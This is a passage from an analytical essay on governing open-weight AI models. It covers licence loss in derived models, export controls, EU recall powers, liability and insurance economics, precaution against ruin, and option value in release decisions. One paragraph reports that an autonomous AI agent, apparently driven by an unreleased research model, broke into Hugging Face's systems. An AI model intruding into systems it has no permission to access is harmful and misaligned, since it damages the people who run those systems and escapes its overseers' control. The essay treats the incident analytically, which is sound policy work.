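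Xu and colleagues fitted a curve in which the share of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved every 1.31 generations. They also asked whether an outsider could tell from public evidence which restrictions applied to a given model. After one generation, this was possible for 38% of models. The share fluctuated over the next few generations and fell to 9% at the seventh, which the researchers call the "governance horizon" because fewer than a fifth of models can be audited from there on.

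These figures measure whether restrictions remained visible, and the study did not test whether people complied with the ones that did. A restriction may still bind someone who has never seen it, but a platform can't enforce terms it can't find. Terms get lost partly because each person who uploads an adapted model has to restate them. Xu and colleagues found no comparable collapse among Python software packages, which list the other packages they depend on in machine-readable form.

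The researchers also simulated remedies that Hugging Face could adopt. A rule that adapted models inherit their parents' terms helped only if the platform enforced it almost perfectly, because many model family trees contain no stated terms to inherit. Requiring people to declare terms where none were stated helped even with moderate enforcement.

Restrictions also disappear when someone builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from training dataset to model to application. In chains where every stage declared a licence, licences written specially for AI survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, while permissive licences survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time. The licence for StarCoder, a model that writes code, bans certain uses, but 314 of the 321 applications built on it that declared a licence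 had dropped those terms. An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

Both studies probably overstate the number of actual breaches, since an application's label may describe only its own code. The 2026 study also covers only models with declared training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Even so, a developer would be unwise to plan on a licence to control a dangerous model.

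### Export controls and computing power

Governments can act on companies that a developer has no power over. The export-control order of June 2026 worked because Anthropic could still switch Fable 5 off. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can also work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, which are points that many users have to go through, such as a chip maker or a large cloud company.

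American politicians have debated one version of this, making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Liability for hosting could drive a model off American servers, but it would not remove copies from servers in other countries or from people's homes. An essay in Just Security adds that export controls do little about misuse by people inside the country that imposes them.

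Computing power is easier to control than published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares the weights to encryption software, which anyone can copy, and contrasts them with uranium centrifuges, which inspectors can find and count. It recommends that governments regulate hardware instead of weights, with independent audits and expiry dates to guard against political abuse.

Whether cloud companies could stop people from running a released model depends largely on its size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Compressed to four bits per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which requires 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent those chips, and the cloud company could refuse them. Mage-Flow needs only 18 to 20 gigabytes, which a single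 high-end graphics card can supply.

Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is somewhat reassuring, but it may not last, because a well-equipped team can remove the safeguards and sell access to the modified model, or use the large model's answers to train a small one that runs on ordinary computers. A cloud company also has to know what its customers are running before it can refuse them, and many customers have good reasons to keep their work private.

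### Why a released model's danger changes

A developer judges a model's danger before release, but people may use copies of it for years afterwards. What people can do with a copy changes a good deal over that time, even if the file itself doesn't, and the developer has little influence over the direction of that change.

A released model can become more dangerous as the tools around it improve. Someone may write software that lets an old model run programs, check its own results and keep working on one task for hours. Others may retrain it on specialist data or compress it to run on cheaper machines. Safeguards built into the weights may slow some of this down, but once one skilled team defeats them, it can publish the altered model for everyone else.

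Stronger defences reduce the danger from a model whose weights are public. Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026). Once a vulnerability is fixed, attackers can no longer use a model to exploit it.

Suppose a widely used program has 50 serious flaws, and a newly released open-weight model can find 10 of them. Three months later, someone publishes better software for running the model, and the same weights can now find 25. The model developer's original test is now badly out of date. After another three months, the program's makers use a newer model to find and repair 40 flaws, including 22 of those 25. The old weights can now find only three flaws on an updated machine, but all 25 can still be exploited on machines without the repairs.

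Newer models also reduce an old model's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already create. A criminal who can freely download a much better model gains little from the old one. But the old model is just as capable as before, and the world may be more dangerous overall. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases can add a great deal of risk together even if each adds an acceptable amount.

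Closed models' lead over open ones gives defenders some time. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead at about six months and argues that closed AI systems, if they are safe, could use that time to warn people and prepare for dangerous open ones. This argument is about AI systems trying to take over, and the essay describes misuse by people as more troubling. Six months may be enough to fix security flaws in a browser if the company with the leading model shares the flaws it finds. It is much less likely to be enough to develop a vaccine and give it to most of the population.

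In their framework, Tse and colleagues weigh what a model makes possible, and for whom, against how much harm a society can absorb, so the same model can be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. They accept that if a model moves into their most dangerous category after release, the wider ecosystem has to respond. Developers should therefore leave a margin for later improvements when they test a model before release, and test it again when much better tools appear. A bad result at that point would come too late for a recall, but developers could still warn the makers of vulnerable software.

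### Laws that assume a developer can recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's AI Office may discuss the matter with the provider first. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

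The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines recall as any measure that aims to get an AI system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawal aims only to stop further supply. Because the definition of recall depends on the measure's aim, a developer that deletes its pages, sends takedown notices and asks users to stop has arguably carried out a recall, even if thousands of copies are still running. The definition covers AI systems, but Article 93 concerns recalling models, so it is not entirely clear what recalling a model requires.

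This power is strong for a hosted model, as the shutdown of June 2026 suggests, but for an open-weight model it is closer to a power to demand what Meta attempted with LLaMA. The Commission may also be able to use it on some adapted models. Tse and colleagues explain that under the EU's code of practice, someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider. The Commission could then send a request to that person, if it knew who they were.

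Under SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, developers could not have begun training a very large model without a way to shut it down fully. The bill limited a full shutdown to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, after open-source developers objected that earlier wording might make them responsible for other people's copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

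Developers could have met that shutdown duty, but it would not have affected copies outside their control. To prevent harm from those copies, the bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass deaths from a weapon.

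## What money and emergency response can restore after a catastrophe

A ban on dangerous releases would not cover every disaster, because a model can do serious harm while its weights stay on the developer's servers. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a lawsuit against OpenAI in which the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that the company's chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. OpenAI can change how the chatbot answers other users, but if the estate wins, the most the court can give Raine's family is money.

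### What each kind of help restores

Suppose attackers use a hosted model to shut down a city's electricity for a week. Some patients die, food spoils and businesses lose income. Different groups of people then receive different kinds of help.

| Help | Who receives it | What it can restore | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation from the developer | Injured people, bereaved families, business owners | Lost income, property, the cost of care | Deaths and permanent injuries |
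| The developer's liability insurance | The developer, and victims through it | The developer's ability to pay | Losses above the policy's limit |
| Victims' own insurance | People and firms with a policy | Property and income | Anything the policy excludes |
| Emergency response | People still in danger | Power, water, hospital services | Harm done before help arrived |

Compensation and insurance move a loss from one person to others who can bear it more easily. Emergency response can reduce the number of deaths, but it has to arrive within hours, while a lawsuit may take years.

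*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the total cost of the 11 September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $42 billion for property and $14 billion for loss of life. Most of the rest came from fear, which changed how people spent. Insurers also began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Many bank loans required terrorism cover, so airlines grounded aircraft and developers stopped major building projects until the federal government stepped in.

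A government guarantee could therefore reverse a good part of the largest loss in dollar terms, but it could not reverse the deaths, which are the smallest loss by that measure. A recovery plan that ranked losses by dollar value would wrongly give the deaths the lowest priority.

Some disasters would also be too large for insurers to cover. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes from nuclear accidents that only governments can reliably ensure full compensation when losses exceed what insurers can cover. Governments get the money from taxpayers, some of whom may be victims themselves.

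### Liability and safety rules

The prospect of paying compensation might still prevent harm by making developers careful. The economist Steven Shavell compared this approach, known as liability, with safety regulation in two 1984 papers. Under liability, the state makes the injurer pay after harm occurs, whereas under regulation it sets rules in advance.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Liability has the advantage when firms know more about their risks than the regulator does, and it is usually cheaper to run because courts act only when something goes wrong. Regulation has the advantage when injurers could not pay for all the harm they cause, or when victims might never sue them.

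AI developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. But they could also cause more harm than they can pay for, and a victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. Both problems favour regulation. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation alone leads to exactly the right precautions, and that using both is generally best.

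A firm may be too poor to pay for the harm it causes. For example, a developer with $10 billion in assets might have a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. A precaution costing $0.3 billion would halve that chance.

| In billions of dollars | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Developer's expected liability | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

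The precaution costs $0.3 billion and avoids $0.5 billion in harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But the developer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so it would be spending $0.3 billion to save itself $0.05 billion. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it would owe. The developer would need about $60 billion at stake before liability alone justified the precaution.

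That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would impose this rule for catastrophic harm. One of its findings is that no individual victim or company using the AI model could absorb or insure such losses. In the worst cases, the losses would also be more than the developer could pay.

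Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. For example, a developer with less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it might avoid liability by choosing the safer release, because a jury could decide that it had taken reasonable care.

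A negligence rule also helps in the smaller example, but not enough. If taking the precaution guaranteed that a court would clear the developer, it would remove the whole $0.1 billion of expected liability. That would double the incentive, but the saving would still be only a third of what the precaution costs.

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, doubts that developers' lack of money is the main problem. By his mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion claim, while many start-ups could not. Some of those start-ups have grown much larger since. A firm may also care about future profits that don't appear among its assets. But Trout suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they are competing for a market they think is worth far more. If so, making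 a developer richer or better insured would not by itself make it careful.

Liability also creates two incentives that matter for a preventive gate. Developers have a reason not to investigate dangers, because doing so creates evidence that a victim's lawyer can use. Ramakrishnan also points out that a developer's servers can log who used a hosted model and how, whereas downloaded copies leave victims with much less proof of which model an attacker used. This gives a developer worried about lawsuits a perverse reason to publish the weights. Negligence law partly offsets that incentive, because a court may find the publication itself careless. Ramakrishnan concludes that rules that apply before harm occurs are urgently needed.

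California has moved partway towards such rules. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that S.B. 53, the successor to the vetoed S.B. 1047, requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. The law does not focus on liability, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is very little compared with either amount in the example above.

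### Damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters where nobody could compensate the victims. To make liability work despite this, he proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for smaller incidents that could have gone much worse. A developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had money and a court could still collect it.

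In the example, the possible harm exceeds what the developer could pay by $90 billion. At a 1% chance, that excess adds $0.9 billion of expected harm that the developer would not pay for. Suppose the same weakness in the model has a 10% chance of causing a minor incident. If a court charged the developer $9 billion for each such incident, the developer's expected costs would rise by the missing $0.9 billion. If the precaution also halves the chance of the minor incident, it now saves the developer about $0.5 billion in expected costs, so the developer buys it.

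This calculation works only if near misses are common. If the minor incident had only a 2% chance, the court would have to charge $45 billion, which the developer doesn't have. In a discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter disasters that rarely come with smaller warnings. A virus that works the first time somebody releases it might give no warning.

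Courts would also need a believable estimate of the catastrophe's probability, and small errors in it would change the damages by billions. A developer could respond by preventing the minor incidents without reducing the main danger, for example with a filter that stops clumsy users but not skilled ones.

### Compulsory insurance and shared liability

Insurance could also make the developer pay before a catastrophe happens. If the law made the developer insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $0.5 billion with it (treating the 1% as a yearly chance). The developer would buy the precaution to get the discount. This requires an insurer that can tell whether the precaution works, and it requires legal liability. The Institute for Law & AI points out in its comments on a draft California report (2025) that a firm nobody can sue has no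 liability to insure.

The larger problem is that no such policy exists. Trout puts the limit of commercial cover for a single company at about $20 billion. With that much insurance and $10 billion in assets, the developer and its insurer would together save $0.15 billion from the precaution, half its cost. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

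Trout prefers a narrower law that would require only the few leading developers to insure, only against named catastrophes, and for at least about $2 billion each. They could not use their own insurance subsidiaries, because a subsidiary would have little reason to be strict with its parent company. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects ordinary insurance companies to stop offering such cover much beyond $500 million, so developers would probably have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as American nuclear operators did. A mutual could inspect its members and pay for safety research that no single member would fund.

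Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making the leading companies collectively liable for catastrophic damages, which would give them a reason to watch one another. If six developers with $10 billion each were jointly liable for every claim, they would have $60 billion at stake. The precaution would then save the group $0.3 billion, which is exactly what it costs. The careless firm would still save only $0.05 billion, so the other five would need some power to inspect it and make it take the precaution. Competitors guard the relevant information closely, and an American law could not easily bind a developer in China.

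The usual precedent for covering catastrophic losses from AI is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for American reactor accidents. By Trout and colleagues' figures, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backstops the rest. The arrangement gets money to victims sooner, but as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Catastrophic Liability*, capping what operators owe does not limit the harm. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar scheme for AI, but not as a substitute for regulation.

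These proposals would probably make some developers more careful and leave victims of medium-sized disasters better off. They work by giving developers a financial reason to prevent harm, so they support a gate at least as much as they replace one.

### When averages mislead

The calculations so far multiply a loss by its probability. This works well when whatever is lost can be replaced. An insurer that covers 1,000 vans, each with a 2% yearly chance of a crash, pays for about 20 crashes a year out of premiums. It starts the next year with roughly the same amount of money and the same number of insured vans.

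Suppose an investor puts everything into one venture each year, with a 98% chance of gaining 10% and a 2% chance of losing it all. Across many such investors, the average fortune after 30 years is about nine and a half times the original stake. Yet 45% of them have nothing, and they can't recover in later good years because they have nothing left to invest.

Probability theorists call this ruin. If the chance of ruin each year is *p*, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − *p*. Surviving two years means surviving the first and then the second, so the chances multiply, and after *n* years the chance of having survived is

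(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A risk that looks acceptable in any one year can be too high over a generation. If the yearly risk *p* is 2% and *n* is 30 years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Cutting the yearly risk to 1% raises that chance to 74%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to 97%.

The formula assumes that the risk stays the same every year and that the years are independent. If the risk started at 2% and halved every year, the chance of surviving forever would be about 96%. So somebody who accepts a small risk of ruin once to become much safer is not making the same mistake as somebody who accepts it every year. For an AI developer, the risk may need to be counted per release rather than per year, because each new model adds its own small chance of ruin.

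Bankruptcy can ruin a company and a blackout can kill a patient, but only extinction, or something close to it, would make recovery impossible for everyone.

### The precautionary argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, build a general rule on this mathematics. If an action might cause severe harm to the public as a whole, and science can't show with near-certainty that it is safe, then nobody should take it. The people who propose the action have to prove that it is safe. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

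1. Some harms stay where they happen. Others spread through connected systems and can destroy the whole.
2. Destruction of the whole lasts forever, so its cost is effectively infinite.
3. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite cost, is still infinite. No finite benefit can outweigh it.
4. Even a small risk becomes a near-certainty if people keep taking it. At one in ten thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 exposures is about 37%.
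5. Evidence of ruin arrives too late to use, so a good record so far proves little.
6. People should therefore refuse actions that risk ruin for everybody, and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for the rest.

Doubt about the science makes the case for caution stronger on this view, because wider uncertainty leaves more room for the worst outcome.

The standard objection is that the principle forbids too much. Nothing is perfectly safe, so a person who followed it could never cross the road. Sunstein, one of the principle's best-known critics, warns that precautions carry risks of their own, and that applies here. Refusing to build an AI model might mean going without a vaccine it would have helped design.

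Taleb and colleagues reply that a mistake in crossing the road endangers one person and does not spread to everyone else. They accuse Sunstein of failing to separate local harm from global ruin. They would let people take any number of local risks, since local failures teach others what to avoid. They apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread, but not to small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident stays regional and scientists have studied the risks at length.

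This deals with the road-crossing example, but the vaccine example is harder. If building the model and refusing to build it both carry some chance of ruin, step 3 assigns infinite harm to both choices, so it gives no way to compare them. A second weakness is that the argument depends almost entirely on whether a harm counts as systemic, and many biologists would reject the paper's judgment on that question for the crops.

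Step 3 is also a stronger claim than most decisions about AI require. A model-assisted attack that killed a million people would be horrific, but humanity would survive it, so the harm is very large but finite. A developer can justify a gate against such an attack by ordinary expected harm, as long as it counts all the deaths, most of which the firm's own accounts leave out. The argument from ruin adds something when the harm could spread without limit, or when the developer intends to take the same risk repeatedly.

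Taleb and colleagues themselves accept that some risks are small enough to treat as zero. Somebody then has to decide how small a risk must be and what evidence would show that it is that small. Nuclear regulators have spent decades on this problem.

### Practical elimination in nuclear safety

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many national regulators draw on, requires reactor designers to "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that could lead to an early or large release of radioactive material. Designers must either make the sequence physically impossible or show, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

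The IAEA calls a radioactive release early if people outside the plant would need protection but evacuation or other measures would probably not be fully effective in time. It calls a release large if protective measures limited in area and duration would not be enough. These definitions resemble the test for AI failures that compares the time a response takes with the time available. Nuclear designers have to eliminate accidents that would cause an early or large release, but may plan to manage other accidents.

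A designer lists the ways a severe accident could break or bypass the containment building, such as an explosion of hydrogen from overheated fuel, and then adds features to guard against each one, such as devices that burn off hydrogen before it builds up. Under IAEA guidance, a designer cannot rely only on a calculated probability below some cut-off, because the calculation may leave something out. Regulators still approve reactors under this requirement, so it avoids the paralysis that critics of precaution fear. However, it is expensive, and regulators may not be able to apply all of it to plants built before it existed.

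The International Atomic Energy Agency requires emergency plans. Its approach, defence in depth, has five levels, from preventing faults to protecting the public after a radioactive release. Each level exists in case the earlier ones fail. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people. Kierans and colleagues cite the accident as a case of overlooked risks.

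A reactor designer has to prevent an early release of radioactive material and the operator has to have an evacuation plan, and neither safeguard replaces the other. An AI developer could likewise set a gate for harms that no response could keep up with, and also prepare in case the gate fails. Prevention would be harder for the developer than for a reactor designer. Engineers know the main ways a containment building can break and can test hydrogen burners in a laboratory, but a developer has to anticipate what strangers will try to do with a model whose abilities it is still discovering.

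## Choosing between releasing weights now, waiting and hosting

A developer still discovering what its model can do could publish the weights now, keep the model private until it knows more, or host it and learn from how people use it. Only publishing the weights cannot be undone. Economists worked out in the 1970s how much irreversibility should count against an action.

### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out the value of keeping a choice open, such as what to do with the redwood forest. Claude Henry developed the same idea that year. Analysts usually replaced each uncertain benefit with its average and chose the option with the larger total. That understates the case for leaving the forest alone, because someone who has kept both options can choose the better one once the uncertainty is resolved.

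*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) defines option value as the difference between two expected values. Suppose A and B are the uncertain values of developing and preserving the land later. Someone who will learn both before choosing can expect E[max(A, B)], the average of whichever value turns out higher. Someone who must choose without knowing them can expect only max(E[A], E[B]), the higher of the two averages. The first is never smaller than the second, and the option value is the first minus the second.

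An irreversible action can still be worth taking after option value is counted. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) repeats Arrow and Fisher's warning that irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce ignorance. A developer that keeps a model private for six months without studying it therefore gains little from waiting.

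### A worked example

Suppose a model would bring the public a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. Nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous, but there is a 10% chance that it is, in which case releasing its weights would cause harm of 150.

Releasing the weights now gives the public 20 in benefits and 15 in expected harm, so it is worth 5.

If the developer waits, it gives up the first period's benefit and uses the time to run a test that always gives the right answer. The model has a 90% chance of passing, in which case it brings 10 in the second period, so waiting has an expected value of 9.

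If the developer hosts the model first, the public gets a benefit of 10 in the first period. A dangerous model does harm of 30 before the developer notices and withdraws it, so the expected harm, allowing for the chance that the model is safe, is 3. The second period is again worth 9 on average, because the developer continues only if the model is safe. Hosting is therefore worth 10 − 3 + 9 = 16.

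| Choice | If the model is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −130 | 5 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Host first | 20 | −20 | 16 |

Without the test, releasing in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so a developer that had waited would do better to keep the model private and get 0. The test raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9, and Fisher defines the option value as this increase of 9. The OECD counts only the gain over the best immediate commitment, which here is 9 − 5 = 4.

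Hosting is the best of the three options here because people benefit while the developer learns, and the developer can still withdraw the model, provided it acts in time. If a dangerous hosted model caused more than 100 in harm before withdrawal, waiting would be better. If the developer withdrew the model too late to prevent any of the 150 in harm, hosting would be worth only 4, making it the worst option. That could happen if the model helped someone start an epidemic in its first week.

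### Changing the assumptions

Real tests miss things. Suppose the test catches a share *c* of dangerous models and the developer releases whatever passes. A dangerous model that slips through brings a benefit of 10 and harm of 150, so waiting is worth

9 − 14(1 − *c*)

This falls to 5 when *c* is about 71%. With a worse test, waiting is worse than releasing now, because the developer gives up a period of benefit and then takes much the same risk. Waiting for a test that caught every dangerous model but also failed more than 44% of safe ones would be no better than releasing now.

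Another developer might publish an equivalent model, with probability *q*. If we assume the harm would then happen whatever the original developer did, and count only the harm that its own release adds, releasing now is worth 5 + 15*q*. That is more than 9 when *q* is above about 27%.

The 27% figure is based on the assumption that the other model causes all of the harm and provides none of the benefit. If the two models were equivalent, people would get the benefits from the other one too. The original developer's choice would then make no difference whenever the other model appeared, and waiting would be at least as good as releasing at any value of *q*. The real situation is probably between these two cases. A developer that relies on this argument should be able to name the benefits that only its own release would bring.

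The best choice also depends on the size of the harm. If the harm were below 110, releasing now would be better than waiting for even a perfect test. If it were 1,500, releasing now would be worth −130, and the realistic alternative to waiting would be never to release the model. Waiting would then be the better choice only if the test caught more than about 94% of dangerous models.

The example treats the 10% as known, the test as free and the hosted weights as safe from theft. It doesn't discount the future, and it assumes that a later release does as much harm as an early one. It also gives the harm a finite value, which is a mistake for extinction if the argument from ruin is right. Estimates of the danger may matter more than correcting any of these simplifications. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value affected the decision much less than ordinary questions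 about what the forests were worth. In the example here, releasing now would have a negative expected value if the chance of danger were 14% instead of 10%.

The developer in the example also counts everyone's gains and losses as its own, which a company may not do. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models a firm that can either publish its GPT, which it cannot undo, or keep it closed for another period. Staying closed preserves the option to publish later, but demand for paid access depends on how good the open alternatives are. Whatever its own tests have found, a firm may therefore feel most pressure to publish when a rival's open model catches up.

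### When only use reveals the danger

Waiting helped in the example because the developer could test the model without deploying it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Sometimes people can learn only by acting, as when an oil company drills exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. That strengthens the case for drilling some wells, though not necessarily for developing the whole field.

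Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models AI adoption when regulators can detect harm only if people use the technology, and wider use makes detection more likely. With a benefit of 10 a period, possible damage of 100 a period and no discounting, adoption would be worthwhile up to a 10% chance of damage if regulators could learn nothing. If they can learn from use and reverse course, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 18%. If they can learn but can't reverse course, immediate full adoption is best only up to about 5%.

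*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns about the risks over time and finds that gradual adoption is best. Gans, who favors faster adoption, attributes the disagreement to how people learn about the risks. AI developers can probably find some dangers in the laboratory and others only in use. Hosting lets them learn from use while they can still withdraw the model, and Gans's case for speed is strongest when adoption is reversible. His argument is mainly about harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyber threats, and it offers little help where the first sign of danger might be mass death.

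### The case for releasing

In the example, the public gets a benefit of 10 however it gets access to the model. Advocates of open weights would say this leaves out many of the benefits of openness. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of them.

One benefit of releasing weights is independent scrutiny. Outside researchers with the weights can examine a model's inner workings and repeat one another's experiments, which is harder with closed models because developers regularly retire them. Some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including when they are abusive, also requires a model without safety filters. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* adds that open models about as capable as today's help outsiders study how to keep AI under human control and make the public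 more aware of what AI can do. But some research requires more than the weights. For example, researchers also need a model's training data to trace how it acquired a bias.

Releasing weights also spreads power, because anyone who has them can decide what the model will do, rather than the developer deciding for everybody. Kapoor and colleagues add that if thousands of applications depend on one model, they may all fail together. This happened on a small scale when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which calls for better management of open-weight risks, accepts that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power. Open weights do less to reduce concentration among chip makers and cloud companies, because people still need hardware to run the models.

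Defenders may need open models in an emergency. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with commercial hosted models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, running it on their own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. OpenAI later identified one of its own unreleased research models as the main driver of the intrusion. Commey points out that hosted providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode, or that responders could keep a vetted, unpublished model, but in this case an open model was already available and it worked.

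Commey also asks whom a developer delays by withholding a model. Skilled attackers may steal the weights or find a substitute, while a small charity that maintains software may have no other source. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ a year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is

e^(−λ*t*)

In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the unreleased model, and defenders take about 1.43. After a year, 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so a release that was equally useful to both groups would add more to defence. It would also help amateur attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model.

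Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with built-in safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, early access for chosen defenders followed by release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. The share for permanent control ranged from 7.7% to 32.3% depending on how far Commey let the assumptions vary. Users of Commey's model must also enter how much harm a catastrophe would do, so the results can't show whether a particular AI model is too dangerous to publish.

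Finally, delay can cause permanent loss. The OECD's example is climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids wasting money but allows irreversible warming to continue. Defenders who have to wait for a model may likewise suffer break-ins that its later release cannot undo, as Mythos 5's users might have in June 2026. In the worked example, releasing now is better than waiting if the delay causes a permanent loss of more than 4.

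### How much evidence should it take to block a release?

Some supporters of open weights conclude that governments should almost never block a release. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the Drupal web software project, argues that a government should need extraordinary evidence to do so. It should have clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other existing tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, though he thought there would eventually be one.

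There are good reasons to require clear evidence of danger before a government blocks a release. Officials can abuse a power to block publication, and rules that only the largest companies can satisfy would protect those companies from competition. But a developer deciding whether to release its own model isn't censoring anyone, and it would be a mistake to hold its decision to the same standard. In the worked example, waiting for a perfect test is better than releasing now once the chance of danger passes about 7%. A 7% chance is not clear evidence of danger, so a developer that demanded such evidence before waiting would release many models that it ought to test first.

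Buytaert's other condition is that blocking must reduce the danger. One objection is that people will simply get the model elsewhere. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that governments ban guns even though some criminals still obtain them. An American ban could reach hosting sites and cloud companies, and would make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary businesses. He concedes that foreign facilities are a gap and wants cooperation with China to close it. If a model is blocked before its weights are published, there are no copies to track down, so whether blocking reduces the danger depends on whether somebody else has, or soon will have, an equivalent model.

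### What marginal risk leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues would answer that question by measuring marginal risk. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. describe the threat and who would carry it out;
2. estimate the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
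6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps themselves and found that open image models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could retrain the models on images of a particular victim and defences were weak. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They made that judgement in February 2024, before open models could carry out long stretches of a simulated cyberattack by themselves, so it needs redoing.

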